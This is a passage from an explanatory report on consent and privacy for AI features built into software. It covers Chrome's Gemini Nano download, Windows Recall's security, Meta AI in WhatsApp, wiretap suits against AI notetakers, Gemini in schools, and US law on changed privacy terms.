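Google told Engadget that it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024. It said the model powers scam detection and tools for web developers "without sending your data to the cloud", and that Chrome removes it if the device runs low on resources. Google did not dispute in its statement that Chrome downloads the model without asking. It said that in February 2026 it had begun rolling out a switch in Chrome's settings that removes the model and stops further downloads.

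Hanff had written that home users could stop the downloads only by changing hidden experimental settings or uninstalling Chrome, but Engadget pointed out that he seemed to have missed the switch. According to the Google help page described in Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants* (2026), the switch stops the downloads, while deleting the file doesn't. But Android Authority had also reported in May that the switch wasn't yet available to all users, so Hanff's advice was probably right for some of them.

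Parisa Tabriz, who runs Chrome at Google, defended the download by saying that people could opt out, according to a later post on That Privacy Guy. Hanff replied that European law generally requires consent before a company stores something on a person's device. Apart from the legal issue, the opt-out came too late to give users a real choice, because the download on his test profile took less than 15 minutes and nothing on the screen would have prompted a user to look for a setting.

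Google's best argument for installing the model early is scam detection, which only helps if the model is in place before somebody meets a scam. Hanff proposed that Chrome should download the model when a user first tries an AI feature. That would suit a writing tool, but it would leave people without scam protection until they tried such a feature. Scam detection is a fair reason to install the file early, but it doesn't justify doing so without notice, since Chrome could have shown a message with a link to the switch.

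Web developers could find out more than ordinary users could. By September 2025, Google's *Prompt API*, a page for developers, said that Chrome needed 22 GB of free space and an unmetered connection to use the model. Google's public help page gave similar conditions, with about 20 GB of free space, after an update that Android Authority reported in August 2026. The requirement for an unmetered connection largely resolves Hanff's concern that the file could use up a month's data allowance on a capped plan, provided Chrome can tell which connections are metered.

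### The local model and "AI Mode"

Chrome 147 displayed a button labelled "AI Mode" in the address bar. According to Hanff, Chrome sends every query typed into AI Mode to Google's servers, but someone who had read that Chrome now kept an AI model on her computer might well assume that the button used that model. Chrome instead uses the local model for less visible features, such as help with writing in text boxes, page summaries and suggestions for grouping tabs.

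| | Local features | "AI Mode" |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | The user's computer | Google's servers |
| Where people find it | Mostly in right-click menus | The address bar |
| After the user turns off "On-device AI" | May stop working | Keeps working |

Hanff considers the label misleading. "Confusing" is fairer, because the words "AI Mode" don't indicate where the data is processed. But a user who turns off "On-device AI" to protect her privacy loses the features that keep her text on the computer, and keeps the button that sends it to Google. Google comes closest to addressing this on its support page, quoted in Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome's Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*, where it says that some AI features don't use the local models and may still run after the user removes them. This is accurate, but users have to find the support page to read it.

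### The wording change in Chrome 148

In Chrome 147, the text beside the switch said that Chrome could use AI models that run on the device "without sending your data to Google servers". Chrome 148 left those words out. Reddit users noticed, and heise online confirmed the change on one of its Macs (*Chrome*).

Hanff suggested that the old promise might have been false, that Google might be planning to send data from the local model to its servers, or that its lawyers might not have wanted to defend the promise. He publicly asked Tabriz which explanation was right. heise online called the purpose unclear and suggested that Google might want to add results from cloud models or be preparing for the Prompt API, which lets websites use the model in the visitor's browser.

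The Prompt API suggests a less alarming explanation than any of Hanff's. A website can pass what a visitor types to the local model and send the model's answer to its own server. If Google owns the website, the data reaches Google even though the model ran on the visitor's computer, and the old sentence would be wrong. This is a guess, because Google's statement to Engadget did not mention the settings text. In that statement, from the same week, Google still said that the model worked without sending data to the cloud. Neither Hanff nor heise online reported intercepting Chrome's traffic, as Magid did with Siri's, so there is no evidence so far that the local model's own traffic contains people's text.

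The API also makes it harder to promise that a website's AI runs locally. W3C TAG's *Prompt API* contains notes from the World Wide Web Consortium group that reviews proposed web features. In July 2025, one reviewer pointed out that the API's proposers intended to keep the model on the device. Another replied that Apple's platform didn't guarantee this, and that the model's location was irrelevant. If browsers differ, the same website could use a local model in one and a remote model in another.

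Chrome also lets any site with a secure connection run the model without a consent prompt or any sign that it is running, according to *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*, a page by the security company TrendAI. This gives the site use of the user's processor and battery more than access to her data, since the site already has whatever text it gives the model.

The missing words matter to consent even if Chrome's handling of data never changed. Suppose a user read in Chrome 147 that her data wouldn't go to Google, and left the switch on for that reason. After the update, she is still using the feature, but Google no longer states the condition she relied on, and she got no notice of the change. Probably few people had read the text, since the feature is on by default. Those who had were the most careful users, and the update gave them no reason to read it again.

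### Claude Desktop's files in other browsers

Hanff had made a similar complaint on 18 April 2026 about Claude Desktop, Anthropic's program for using its AI model outside a browser. He reported that when Claude Desktop starts, it writes a configuration file into the folders of seven browsers, including Microsoft's Edge and Brave. The file lets a browser extension exchange messages with a program on the computer. Claude Desktop did not ask first, and if the user deleted the files, it wrote them again the next time it started.

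Hanff called this "spyware" in his title, a stronger word than the conduct he describes in his May post warrants. A configuration file sends nothing by itself, and he presents it in that post as advance permission for Claude to automate the browser. But a user who installs one company's program has reason to object when it changes the settings of other companies' programs, especially if it also restores what she deletes. Chrome at least kept its file in its own folder. Hanff estimated that about three million devices were affected, as Anthropic does not publish the figure. His May post mentions no reply from Anthropic.

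### Recall's first design and its return

Recall takes a snapshot of the screen every few seconds, reads the text in it and lets the user search the snapshots later. A person who remembers seeing a red barn can type "red barn" and find the page. The snapshots stay on the computer. Recall needs a Copilot+ PC, a Windows computer with a special chip for running AI models.

The version that Microsoft planned to release in 2024 kept the snapshots on the device but did little else to protect them, which left them exposed to malware running there. According to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*, the database was unencrypted, so any program on the computer could read it. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont used ordinary data-stealing malware to extract data from it before Microsoft's own antivirus program caught the malware.

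In June 2024 Microsoft postponed Recall's general release and said the feature would first go to Windows Insiders, people who volunteer to test early versions of Windows. ITPro's *Windows Recall is launching in October* quotes Microsoft as saying it wanted to offer "a trusted, secure and robust experience" and gather more feedback.

SecurityWeek's *Controversial Windows Recall AI Search Tool Returns With Proof-of-Presence Encryption, Data Isolation* describes the new design Microsoft presented that September. Recall would be off by default, and users could remove it from Windows. Windows would encrypt the snapshots and process them in a protected area of memory that even the computer's administrator could not read. To open Recall, users would have to prove they were present, normally with their face or fingerprint. A filter would try to leave out passwords, card numbers and national identity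 numbers, and an icon would show when Recall was saving snapshots.

Microsoft began releasing this version to owners of Copilot+ PCs in April 2025. ITPro's *Third time lucky?* reported that users had to opt in explicitly before Windows saved anything. The version became available in the European Economic Area that July, according to Microsoft's *Releasing Windows 11 Build 26100.4762 to the Release Preview Channel* (2025). Microsoft's *Retrace your steps with Recall* says that Recall does not share snapshots or the data derived from them with Microsoft or third parties.

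On consent, this is the best of the cases so far. Microsoft asked users for permission before Recall began taking screenshots, rather than relying on the agreement they had accepted with Windows. It asked even though no data was due to leave the computer, but only after public criticism of the first design.

Users who agree to Recall also agree to a filter that works unevenly. The Register tested it on a Copilot+ laptop in August 2025, and The BL:UF summarises the results. Recall left out card details typed into Microsoft's shop and a bank account's numbers, but it saved the screens showing that account's balance and deposits. A user who had read that Recall filters out sensitive information might reasonably have expected it to skip those screens too.

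### The 2026 dispute about Recall's security

Alexander Hagenah, a security specialist in Zürich who had broken the 2024 version, reported a weakness in the new one to Microsoft in March 2026. Microsoft closed the case, and he published a demonstration in April. Once a user unlocks Recall, Windows has to decrypt her snapshots to display them, and other software running under her account can then copy them without administrator rights. Beaumont confirmed the finding independently. Hagenah does not fault the encryption.

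Microsoft replied that Hagenah had not bypassed any security boundary, and that the access he demonstrated was "consistent with intended protections and existing controls". This follows from how Windows normally works, since programs can generally open the same files as the user running them. Malware running under her account could read her letters or take screenshots whether or not she used Recall.

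But the comparison leaves out the record that Recall has already stored. Malware on a computer without Recall can copy the existing files and watch what happens next. With Recall, it might also collect months of pages, messages and documents that the user never saved. Microsoft had also encouraged people to expect more protection. In 2024, Microsoft vice president David Weston said that the new design protected Recall against malware and called it "tied to the user's physical presence", according to SecurityWeek. A user could easily take this to mean that a thief would need her face or fingerprint, but a thief whose software waits for her to unlock Recall might not.

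Microsoft can reasonably argue that Recall follows the ordinary rules of Windows, and the researchers that those rules are too weak for this kind of record. The University of Pennsylvania's security office had already sided with the researchers in April 2025, when it urged its administrators to disable Recall. According to GeekWire (2026), Hagenah has reported further problems to Microsoft and won't publish the details until the company fixes them. GeekWire also found that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers could run Recall, which limits how many people are exposed to the risk.

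### Chung and Badhe's audit of four features

Chung and Badhe made a more systematic comparison by auditing Recall and three other features that Apple, Google and Microsoft have built into or around their operating systems. Apple Foundation Models lets apps use the model on an Apple device, and Android's AICore lets apps on a phone use Gemini Nano. The fourth feature, Apple's Private Cloud Compute, runs on servers. The audit did not cover Chrome's copy of Gemini Nano.

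They scored each feature from 0 to 3 on five subjects, using the companies' public documents. A broad policy or setting earns a 1, and a protection designed for that particular feature earns a 2. A 3 requires tests showing that the protection works, including after updates. A 0 requires evidence that a protection is missing, so they wrote "undetermined" where the documents left an important point open.

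| Feature | Limits on the data it uses | Limits on combining data and drawing inferences | Storage and deletion | Notice of outside tools and remote processing | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Foundation Models | 1 | 1 | 1 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |
| Android AICore and Gemini Nano | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
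| Microsoft Recall | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |

The method makes low scores likely because a company's documents can rarely prove that a protection works. The table is therefore more useful as a list of missing evidence than as a ranking. Recall and Private Cloud Compute have identical scores, although they do nearly opposite things with data. Private Cloud Compute scored 2 for storage because Apple specifies that it doesn't keep requests, while Recall scored 2 because Microsoft lists what Recall keeps and for how long.

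The first two columns show that the published limits are general. A Recall user can exclude apps and websites, for example, but the documents describe no limit that depends on what the user is trying to do. Chung and Badhe left the notice column undetermined for a different reason in each row. Microsoft says that Recall stores and analyses snapshots without the cloud, but Recall also makes some requests for information about web pages, and they could not establish whether it tells the user about these requests. Related functions, such as sending feedback with a screenshot, send data by other routes, which the audit treated separately.

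Both authors and the colleague who helped check the scoring work for Google, which makes one of the four features. In an early trial, one author and this colleague each scored 20 items and disagreed only on the accountability of Google's AICore. The author gave it a 1 and the colleague marked it undetermined. The published table uses the colleague's stricter answer, which is some reassurance about bias. The high agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the author had written the scoring guide and many items had the same answer for every feature. The comparison also leaves out Google's Private AI Compute, which might have shown how the company's own cloud compares with Apple's.

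Chung and Badhe propose tests that would fill the gaps but did not run them. In one, a tester hides an invented word in someone's personal mail, asks the assistant to prepare for a work meeting using only named work files, and checks whether the word affects the answer. In another, the tester deletes a note and then looks for traces of it in summaries, indexes and logs. An independent laboratory could run both tests on a feature that never contacts a server.

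### What local processing settles

If a feature processes everything on the device, its maker doesn't receive the text and can't train on it, keep it or pass it to a model company. Most of the questions raised by Gmail's summaries and GitHub's training then don't apply. Users can partly check that the processing is local by trying the feature with the internet disconnected.

Running a feature on the user's device does not protect the records it creates there. WinFuture's *ChatGPT macht auf Windows Recall* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI had added a feature called Computer History to ChatGPT on the Mac. It records what the user does and stores the record locally without encryption, much as Recall would have done in 2024. Anyone who inspects, repairs, steals or inherits the computer may get the record too. For people who have to share a computer or an unlocked session with someone they fear,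 a searchable history on the device may be more dangerous than a copy on a company's server.

A company that runs a feature locally today is also free to change that later. WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) reports that Microsoft is testing another program for remembering things, which may be called Context Vault. Users would choose each page, document or recording to save, so the program would take no automatic screenshots. But it would use AI models in the cloud, and services such as ChatGPT and Claude could connect to what users had saved. Microsoft has not announced the program, and it is unclear how the cloud models would handle personal data.

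Context Vault would give people more control over what the computer remembers but less assurance about where that data goes. Someone who had turned on Recall because its snapshots never left her PC could easily assume the same of Context Vault, its successor. She would then be as badly informed as the woman with the PDF reader, even though Microsoft had properly asked for her consent to Recall.

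## When someone else agrees on a person's behalf

When the woman with the PDF reader presses "Summarise" on a contract, she also sends out the words of the supplier who signed it. If the supplier never installed the reader, it received no notice of the new feature and has no setting to turn off. The same happens in group chats, calls and school accounts, where one person's or institution's choice can send other people's words to a company they never dealt with.

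### Meta AI in an encrypted chat

WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, which means that only the sender and the intended recipients can read a message. The sender's phone scrambles the text before it passes through the company's servers, and unscrambling it takes a secret key stored on the recipient's device. The company therefore has no readable messages to lose in a data breach or hand to the police. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) explains that this encryption should keep outsiders from learning even the first letter of a message.

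Encryption can't control what happens to a message after it arrives. A recipient can show it to anyone, and an app on the recipient's phone can send a readable copy elsewhere without the recipient doing anything. An assistant in the cloud needs a readable copy because it can't interpret encrypted text.

Meta has built its assistant, Meta AI, into its messaging app WhatsApp. Working from Meta's public documents, Knodel and colleagues found three ways to reach it: the search bar, a separate one-to-one chat, and typing "@Meta AI" in a conversation with other people. Only the last brings the assistant into an encrypted conversation, where it can read messages that mention it and explicit replies to those messages, but not the rest of the chat.

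Suppose a man writes in his family's group, "@Meta AI, my sister's biopsy is on Tuesday, what should we cook for her?" Meta now has a fact about his sister's health that she told only her family. If she uses WhatsApp's reply function to answer, "It's Wednesday now", Meta receives that too, although she never called the assistant. In March 2025, Meta could use such messages for training, and users had no way to opt out.

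In November 2024, the notice WhatsApp showed people when they first opened a chat with Meta AI said that Meta might use "your AI messages" to improve its AI, and that "personal messages" stayed encrypted and never went to Meta. Knodel and colleagues object that people could easily consider a question to Meta AI a personal message. They would rather the notice said plainly that Meta receives the messages in that chat, that they aren't encrypted, and that people should leave out anything sensitive.

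### Four recommendations, and the difficulty of groups

The researchers, whose team covers cryptography, AI and law, make four recommendations for encrypted apps.

| Subject | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Don't train a shared model on encrypted messages | Other users would get answers that depend partly on messages not meant for them |
| Processing | Run the model on the device where possible; otherwise let no third party see the content, and use it only for the user's request | Any readable copy elsewhere breaks the promise of encryption |
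| Disclosure | Don't advertise end-to-end encryption without qualification if third parties use the content by default | People will take the claim to cover everything they type |
| Consent | Keep assistants off until users opt in | People who do nothing keep the protection they had |

The recommendation on processing is stricter than it looks. One method lets a server compute on text that stays encrypted, but a company developing it estimated that running an average-sized language model this way cost about $5,000 per word. The private clouds described earlier rely on protected hardware instead, and Knodel and colleagues argue that this provides a different guarantee from encryption. Cryptographers have tested today's common encryption methods for decades, while researchers keep finding flaws in protected hardware. Developers may have good reasons to use such hardware, but they shouldn't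 call the result end-to-end encrypted.

One objection is that the brother could always have pasted his sister's news into ChatGPT. The researchers answer that pasting is one person's deliberate act, whereas a built-in assistant comes from the company that promised not to read the messages, and that company encourages everyone to use it. This is a good reply about the company's behaviour, but to the sister the two leaks are much the same. The built-in assistant is worse for her mainly because it makes such leaks more frequent.

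Keeping an assistant off by default protects people less in a large group chat than in a two-person chat. EFF wants phones to ask for opt-in consent before their built-in AI can reach encrypted conversations. If phones did this and one person in twenty agreed, there would be a 5% chance that the other person in a two-person chat had the feature on. In a group with twenty other members, the chance that at least one of them had it on would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, if they chose independently. Friends often make similar choices, so the real figure would probably be lower, but a member who refused would still have little protection. If the feature were on by default and one person in twenty turned it off, there would be a 95% chance that the other person had it on even in a two-person chat.

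iMessage has the same problem as WhatsApp. Its conversations are also end-to-end encrypted, but Apple Intelligence can summarise long ones, and Apple began switching Apple Intelligence on by default with iOS 18.3. Turning it off on one phone doesn't stop a friend's phone from summarising the same messages. Some of the processing happens on the phone and some on Apple's private cloud, so Knodel and colleagues say that even people who have turned the feature off should be told about its limits.

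They also advise apps to ask for consent again at reasonable intervals, and to ask separately about using an assistant and about training on what people type. They list group consent among the matters that need care but don't propose a rule for it. Groups also make renewal harder, since someone who joins in June wasn't there when the others agreed in March.

### What WhatsApp has changed since

Meta has since built Private Processing, a private cloud for AI features in WhatsApp and the system in which Trail of Bits listed 28 issues. It addresses one complaint about Meta AI by aiming to keep the text from Meta. But by the researchers' standard it is still protected hardware, and it doesn't require consent from the other people in a conversation.

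A newer feature makes that gap more important. In July 2026, *WhatsApp pracuje na funkci, díky které si s MetaAI popovídáme* (Sobotka, 2026) reported that WhatsApp was starting to test Side Chat, which lets one user privately ask Meta AI about a particular conversation. When someone uses "@Meta AI", the assistant gets the question and the replies to it, whereas Side Chat would work on what other people had already written. If it also hides the question from them, they will lose the only sign they now have that someone has brought in the assistant.

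WhatsApp does offer a defence, a setting known in English as Advanced Chat Privacy, which stops people in a chat from exporting it or using its messages in AI features. Many people learned of it through a hoax. In June 2026, a chain letter in German WhatsApp groups warned that Meta AI would be able to read all private chats unless group administrators turned the setting on "by Saturday". ntv's *Nein, Meta-KI kann nicht auf Whatsapp-Gruppenchats zugreifen* (2026) called the warning nonsense but confirmed that the setting exists. The chain letter was wrong to suggest that Meta would start reading chats by itself, but the setting does address a real risk from other members.

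Similar rumours reached France that autumn, and Carballeda (2026), in *Non Meta IA ne va pas se mettre à lire vos messages*, wrote that Meta had no plans to search people's conversations. In November, Madhyamam's *WhatsApp AI chats are not all end-to-end encrypted* (2026) warned Indian readers that some chats with the AI lack the end-to-end encryption that messages between people have. Nine days later, Deccan Chronicle's *WhatsApp To Use AI To Save Time, Privacy Unchanged* (2026) reported a promise by WhatsApp's chief executive, Kunal Shah, that "personal messages and calls" would stay end-to-end encrypted as the app gained more AI. These reports can all be true, but a reader would have to know that "personal messages" excludes some of what she types into WhatsApp. The researchers found the same ambiguity in the 2024 notice.

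### Notetakers and voice agents

People on a call usually don't know what software the others are running. AI notetakers record or listen to meetings, then transcribe and summarize them. Several people have sued the makers under wiretapping laws. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026), written for the law firm ZwillGen, describes the recent cases.

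Federal and California law differ on how many people have to agree. Under the federal Wiretap Act, one participant's consent is generally enough. The California Invasion of Privacy Act requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, and it has separate rules against intercepting messages in transit and recording mobile calls. A salesman who turns on a notetaker has probably satisfied the federal rule by himself, but not the California one.

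In *Chamberlain v. Granola*, filed in a federal court in California, the plaintiff alleges that the notetaker Granola doesn't send a visible bot into meetings. It captures sound from the user's microphone and speakers, and the plaintiff says the company advertises this invisibility as an advantage. Granola can post a message in the meeting chat or put a watermark on the video, but only if the customer turns these options on. The plaintiff also alleges that on some plans Granola trains its models on anonymised meeting data unless the customer opts out. A participant without an account can't opt out, whereas the judge in *Thele v. Google* told the plaintiffs that they could switch Gemini off.

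The Granola complaint tries to get around the one-person rule through an exception for people who intercept a conversation in order to commit another crime or civil wrong. It names the alleged breaches of California law as the other wrong. The argument is weak if that wrong is not separate from the recording itself, because the exception would then cover much of what the federal rule allows. The plaintiff has a better case if she points to something that happened afterwards, such as training a model on what she said.

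The plaintiff in *Thompson v. SoundHound AI* says she called a Chipotle and reached an AI voice agent made by SoundHound, which transcribed the call and took her name and credit card details. She also says SoundHound kept the information to improve its models and shared call data with outside contractors. She had heard a notice that the call "will be recorded", but it didn't mention SoundHound, so a caller could reasonably think the restaurant was keeping the recording.

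Part of the case depends on whether SoundHound is the restaurant's tool, like a tape recorder, or a third party listening to the call. A company that only processes calls for the restaurant can argue that it is a tool, but that argument is harder to make if it also uses the calls for its own models. Thompson quotes SoundHound's privacy policy to show that it does. She also brought only state claims. Bleicher and Landis think she probably did this to stay in state court, where it can be easier to show enough harm to sue.

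Plaintiffs claim that Otter.ai, another notetaker, trained its transcription tool on users' conversations. The litigation was continuing in August 2026, when the lawyer Ruehr's *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits* advised companies to treat notetakers as tools that capture communications and therefore carry wiretap risks. Bleicher and Landis report only the plaintiffs' allegations in *Thompson* and *Chamberlain*.

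All three disputes involve AI training, which is the hardest part to defend with only one person's consent. A salesman who wants notes of a meeting has a reason to record it, and his customer may well expect him to write things down. But his consent doesn't show that the customer wants to help improve the notetaker company's product.

### Schools and employers

In schools and workplaces, the person who accepts the terms is often not the person using the software. A school district chooses the laptops, the email service and the AI settings for its pupils. About 80% of American classrooms now use Chromebooks, Google's low-cost laptops. A district that bought them in 2018 did so before they had Gemini.

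On 1 December 2026, eight parents from eight states filed a class action against Google on behalf of 11 children in a federal court in Marshall, Texas (Stanciuc, 2026, *Parents sue Google to force Gemini out of US classrooms*). They ask the court to make Google remove Gemini from Chromebooks, from its office programs for education and from school pupils' searches, or at least keep it off unless a parent verifiably consents. They are not seeking money.

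The complaint alleges that Google designed its classroom products to push pupils onto Gemini, with a dedicated keyboard key, a system tray button and a place in Gmail, Docs and Classroom. It also says that administrators struggle to find all the switches and that some learned of the changes from the press. Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026), a statement from the plaintiffs' lawyers, accuses Google of using a monopoly in education to coerce schools. KQED's *Berkeley Parent Joins Class Action Lawsuit Against Google Classroom AI* (2026) reports that the filing calls the technology "defective".

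The parents allege several harms, including to privacy, but the harm to learning gets more attention. They accuse Google of "catalyzing mass cognitive decline" among young people by making it effortless to cheat. They also cite a child-safety benchmark called KORA, on which Gemini 3 Flash scored 24%, compared with 70% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The court has not yet tested these allegations or the evidence for them. The complaint also raises the question of who may accept an AI feature for a child, which would remain even if the parents lost every claim about learning.

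Google responded to the parents' lawsuit by saying, "We give schools and educators control over the technology in their classrooms," according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026). It also said that it designs its tools to support learning, not to maximise screen time, and that it would review the claims.

Schools can control some of this. Los Angeles, one of the country's two largest districts, disabled Google's AI Mode on pupils' devices at the start of the school year and the AI summaries in search results in November, but staff kept access. In September, Los Angeles and New York both announced one-year moratoriums on pupils' use of generative AI. Google said in November that it would turn Gemini off by default for pupils' accounts.

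But Google also said in November that pupils would lose Google Search in class unless their school system opted in to AI features such as the summaries. A district that wants a search engine without AI has to find another supplier, and some are looking. Google has said it can't take AI out of its search products. Three members of Congress have asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate, and some Google employees have petitioned against the opt-in requirement. Consent should include a real chance to refuse without a penalty, but here the administrator who can refuse on the pupils' behalf also faces a penalty for doing so.

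Employees are in a similar position, though they are adults and can sometimes change jobs. Their administrators decide whether Copilot is available, how long it keeps their questions and which companies' models it uses. An employer can also get terms that an individual can't, such as the exemption from training in GitHub's business contracts. But the contract is between the employer and its supplier, so a customer who phones the company, or a job applicant whose interview a recruiter transcribes, has no say in it.

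### Three possible rules

Software makers and lawmakers could decide in several ways whose agreement counts.

| Rule | How it would work in a meeting | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strictest participant decides | The notetaker stays off if anyone objects | Nobody's words go to the company against their will | One person can deny everybody a useful tool |
| Everyone receives notice | The notetaker announces itself and names the company that gets the audio | People can object, leave or watch what they say | Many people can't afford to leave |
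| The administrator decides | The employer sets the rule for all its staff | An expert can check the contract and bargain over it | The people recorded have no say, and outsiders aren't covered |

The strictest rule, which lets any participant veto a notetaker, blocks notetakers more often as groups grow. If one person in ten objects and people decide independently, somebody will object in 19% of two-person meetings and 88% of meetings of twenty. Some of those meetings will include a deaf colleague who relies on live captions, or someone who can't take notes by hand. It would be hard to justify letting another participant veto a deaf colleague's captions, particularly if the software could produce them on her laptop and delete the audio straight away.

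Notice is less of a burden and leaves the tool available. It would have helped the people in the Granola and SoundHound complaints if it had included the company's name and what the company would do with the recording. But a patient is unlikely to walk out of an appointment because the doctor uses a notetaker, and a junior employee won't usually interrupt the head of her department to object. People would also learn to ignore repeated announcements, as they do cookie banners. Notice works best between people who can speak freely, such as friends in a group chat. The brother might have reconsidered there if WhatsApp had reminded him that his sister's news would go to Meta.

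The administrator's rule makes most sense for security checks and contracts, which pupils and junior staff cannot judge for themselves. It works badly when the supplier ties the decision to something else the institution needs, as Google has done with Search. The parents' fallback request would give the choice to families, with Gemini off until they agree. This would protect a child whose parents object, but teachers would have to plan lessons for classes where only some pupils had the assistant, and pupils whose parents never returned the form would go without it.

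These drawbacks come mostly from restricting the use of an assistant, so there is a good case for a stricter rule on training. If a notetaker company excludes a meeting from training because one participant objects, everyone still gets the notes and the deaf colleague keeps her captions. The company loses some data, but it can still ask people who want to contribute. Silence would have to count as a refusal, because a participant who has no account and never hears about the training can't object.

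## When the law requires new consent

A software maker that changes where people's data goes doesn't always have to ask them again. In the United States, whether it does depends mostly on whether the company broke a promise. In the European Union, the company needs a legal ground for the new use, and consent is only one of several. So the woman with the PDF reader could have quite different complaints about the same update in Chicago and in Cologne.

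### Broken promises in the United States

No general federal law in the United States requires companies to get consent before using personal data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC can hold a company to its published privacy policy.

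The FTC first used Section 5 against a changed policy in 2004. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, had promised not to rent out customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 it began renting out their names, addresses and phone numbers, and their children's age ranges and sexes, and then rewrote the policy to allow this. The FTC objected to the renting and to Gateway's applying the new policy to people who had given their details under the old one. In the settlement, Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned and agreed to get customers' opt-in consent before sharing anything it had collected under the earlier policy.

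The FTC has held that position since. A company needs people's affirmative consent when a change is both material, meaning it would probably affect their choices, and retroactive, meaning it covers data the company already holds. The company can usually set looser terms for data it collects later, as long as it tells people clearly.

The FTC's case against Facebook, settled in 2012, concerned users' privacy settings as well as the company's privacy policy. In December 2009 Facebook had made some information public, such as friend lists, even for users who had chosen to restrict it. The settlement required Facebook to get users' affirmative consent before sharing their non-public information with third parties in ways that materially exceeded their privacy settings. Facebook also had to explain the sharing separately from its privacy policy, so adding a paragraph to the policy would not have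 been enough. In 2019 Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty for breaking the order.

That order dealt with sharing outside the company, so it would not have stopped Facebook from training its own model on the same information. In *AI (and other) Companies*, a February 2024 blog post, FTC staff warned that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to start sharing people's data or training AI on it, and to tell them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. They wrote that a company that collected data under one set of commitments "cannot then unilaterally renege on those commitments". They cited Gateway and a 2023 case against a genetic testing company that had widened the range of third parties that could receive existing customers' data without notifying those customers.

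Companies have good reason to take this seriously, but it has less legal force than a regulation. A settlement binds only the company that signed it, and a staff blog post binds nobody. The word "may" also lets a company argue that its notice was clear enough.

### The FTC's position since 2025

After that warning, President Trump replaced the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, with Andrew Ferguson in 2025. According to Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts*, the agency later removed several Khan-era posts about AI from its website, including one on the risk of harm to consumers. The warning about quiet changes seems to have stayed online, since a copy of the page dates from the end of May 2026.

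The agency has also become more cautious about AI cases. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its investigations and past orders for any that unduly burden AI innovation, according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. That December the FTC cited the plan when it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant that had probably helped people write false product reviews. The Rytr order did not concern privacy policies, but setting it aside shows that the FTC is willing to undo its own settlements. Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs Focus on Kids Privacy Sparing Rulemaking* reports that the agency also plans to write few new rules and to keep children's privacy among its priorities.

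The FTC still sues companies over broken privacy promises. It accused the dating site OkCupid and its owner, Match, of deceiving users, and ArentFox Schiff's *FTC's OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints* treats the case as a warning to disclose any sharing with AI platforms. On 29 July 2026 the FTC, California and Utah sued a telehealth provider. According to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026), they allege that it misrepresented its privacy policy and shared patients' health information with advertising platforms.

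Neither case depends on a company rewriting its terms to cover data it already had, and the FTC does not appear to have brought such a case over AI training since its 2024 warning. The agency may have other priorities. Its leaders say they now prefer established legal theories to novel ones, according to Mondaq's *Privacy Law Recap 2025*, but this theory is not new, since the FTC first used it in 2004. Still, a company that quietly changes its terms today faces a smaller risk of federal action than the 2024 warning suggested.

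### What a reasonable user would understand

Individuals can also sue companies, which often cite their privacy policies in defense. In *Calhoun v. Google*, which began in 2020, several Chrome users said they had chosen not to turn on Sync, the feature that copies bookmarks, passwords and browsing data to a Google account. Google had told them in its Chrome notice that the personal information Chrome stored would not go to Google unless they turned Sync on. They said Chrome sent Google their browsing history, identifying codes and IP addresses anyway.

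Google initially won in December 2022. After hearing technical experts, the judge concluded that Google also received this kind of data from other browsers, so she applied Google's general privacy policy, which disclosed the collection, instead of the more specific promise about Chrome. In August 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states overturned that decision. It held that she should have asked what a reasonable user would understand from the various documents, and a reasonable user doesn't know which kinds of data collection are unique to Chrome.

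In *Calhoun v. Google* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California restated the appeals court's test for consent. Consent can be express or implied, but it must be actual. The company's disclosures must "explicitly notify" people of the conduct in dispute, and the court reads them as a reasonable person would. The company has to prove consent because it is a defence.

If the maker of the PDF reader defended the new feature in court, it might cite a clause in its 2018 policy such as "We process your documents to provide our services." Read by itself, that clause would cover the feature, but a reasonable person who had also read that her documents stayed on her laptop would hardly conclude that the maker could send them to two companies. The appeals court's test applies whether or not she read the policy, so a company can't rely on a vague clause even against users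 who skipped it, though it can rely on a clear one.

The June 2026 ruling concerned six claims that an earlier judge had set aside while the parties litigated ten others. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let four of the six proceed, including claims for wiretapping and invasion of privacy, and dismissed the other two. On the wiretap claim, Google argued that websites had consented on their own behalf by installing its code. She refused to presume this, because nothing in the complaint suggested that Google had told the websites what Chrome would send and that they had agreed to it. Google's argument that the plaintiffs had simply used Chrome in its default state also failed, since they were relying on what Google had promised about that state.

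Because the judge had to assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, the ruling doesn't establish that Google lacked consent. She had earlier refused to let them sue on behalf of all affected Chrome users because she found that consent would vary too much from person to person, so they are now suing only for themselves.

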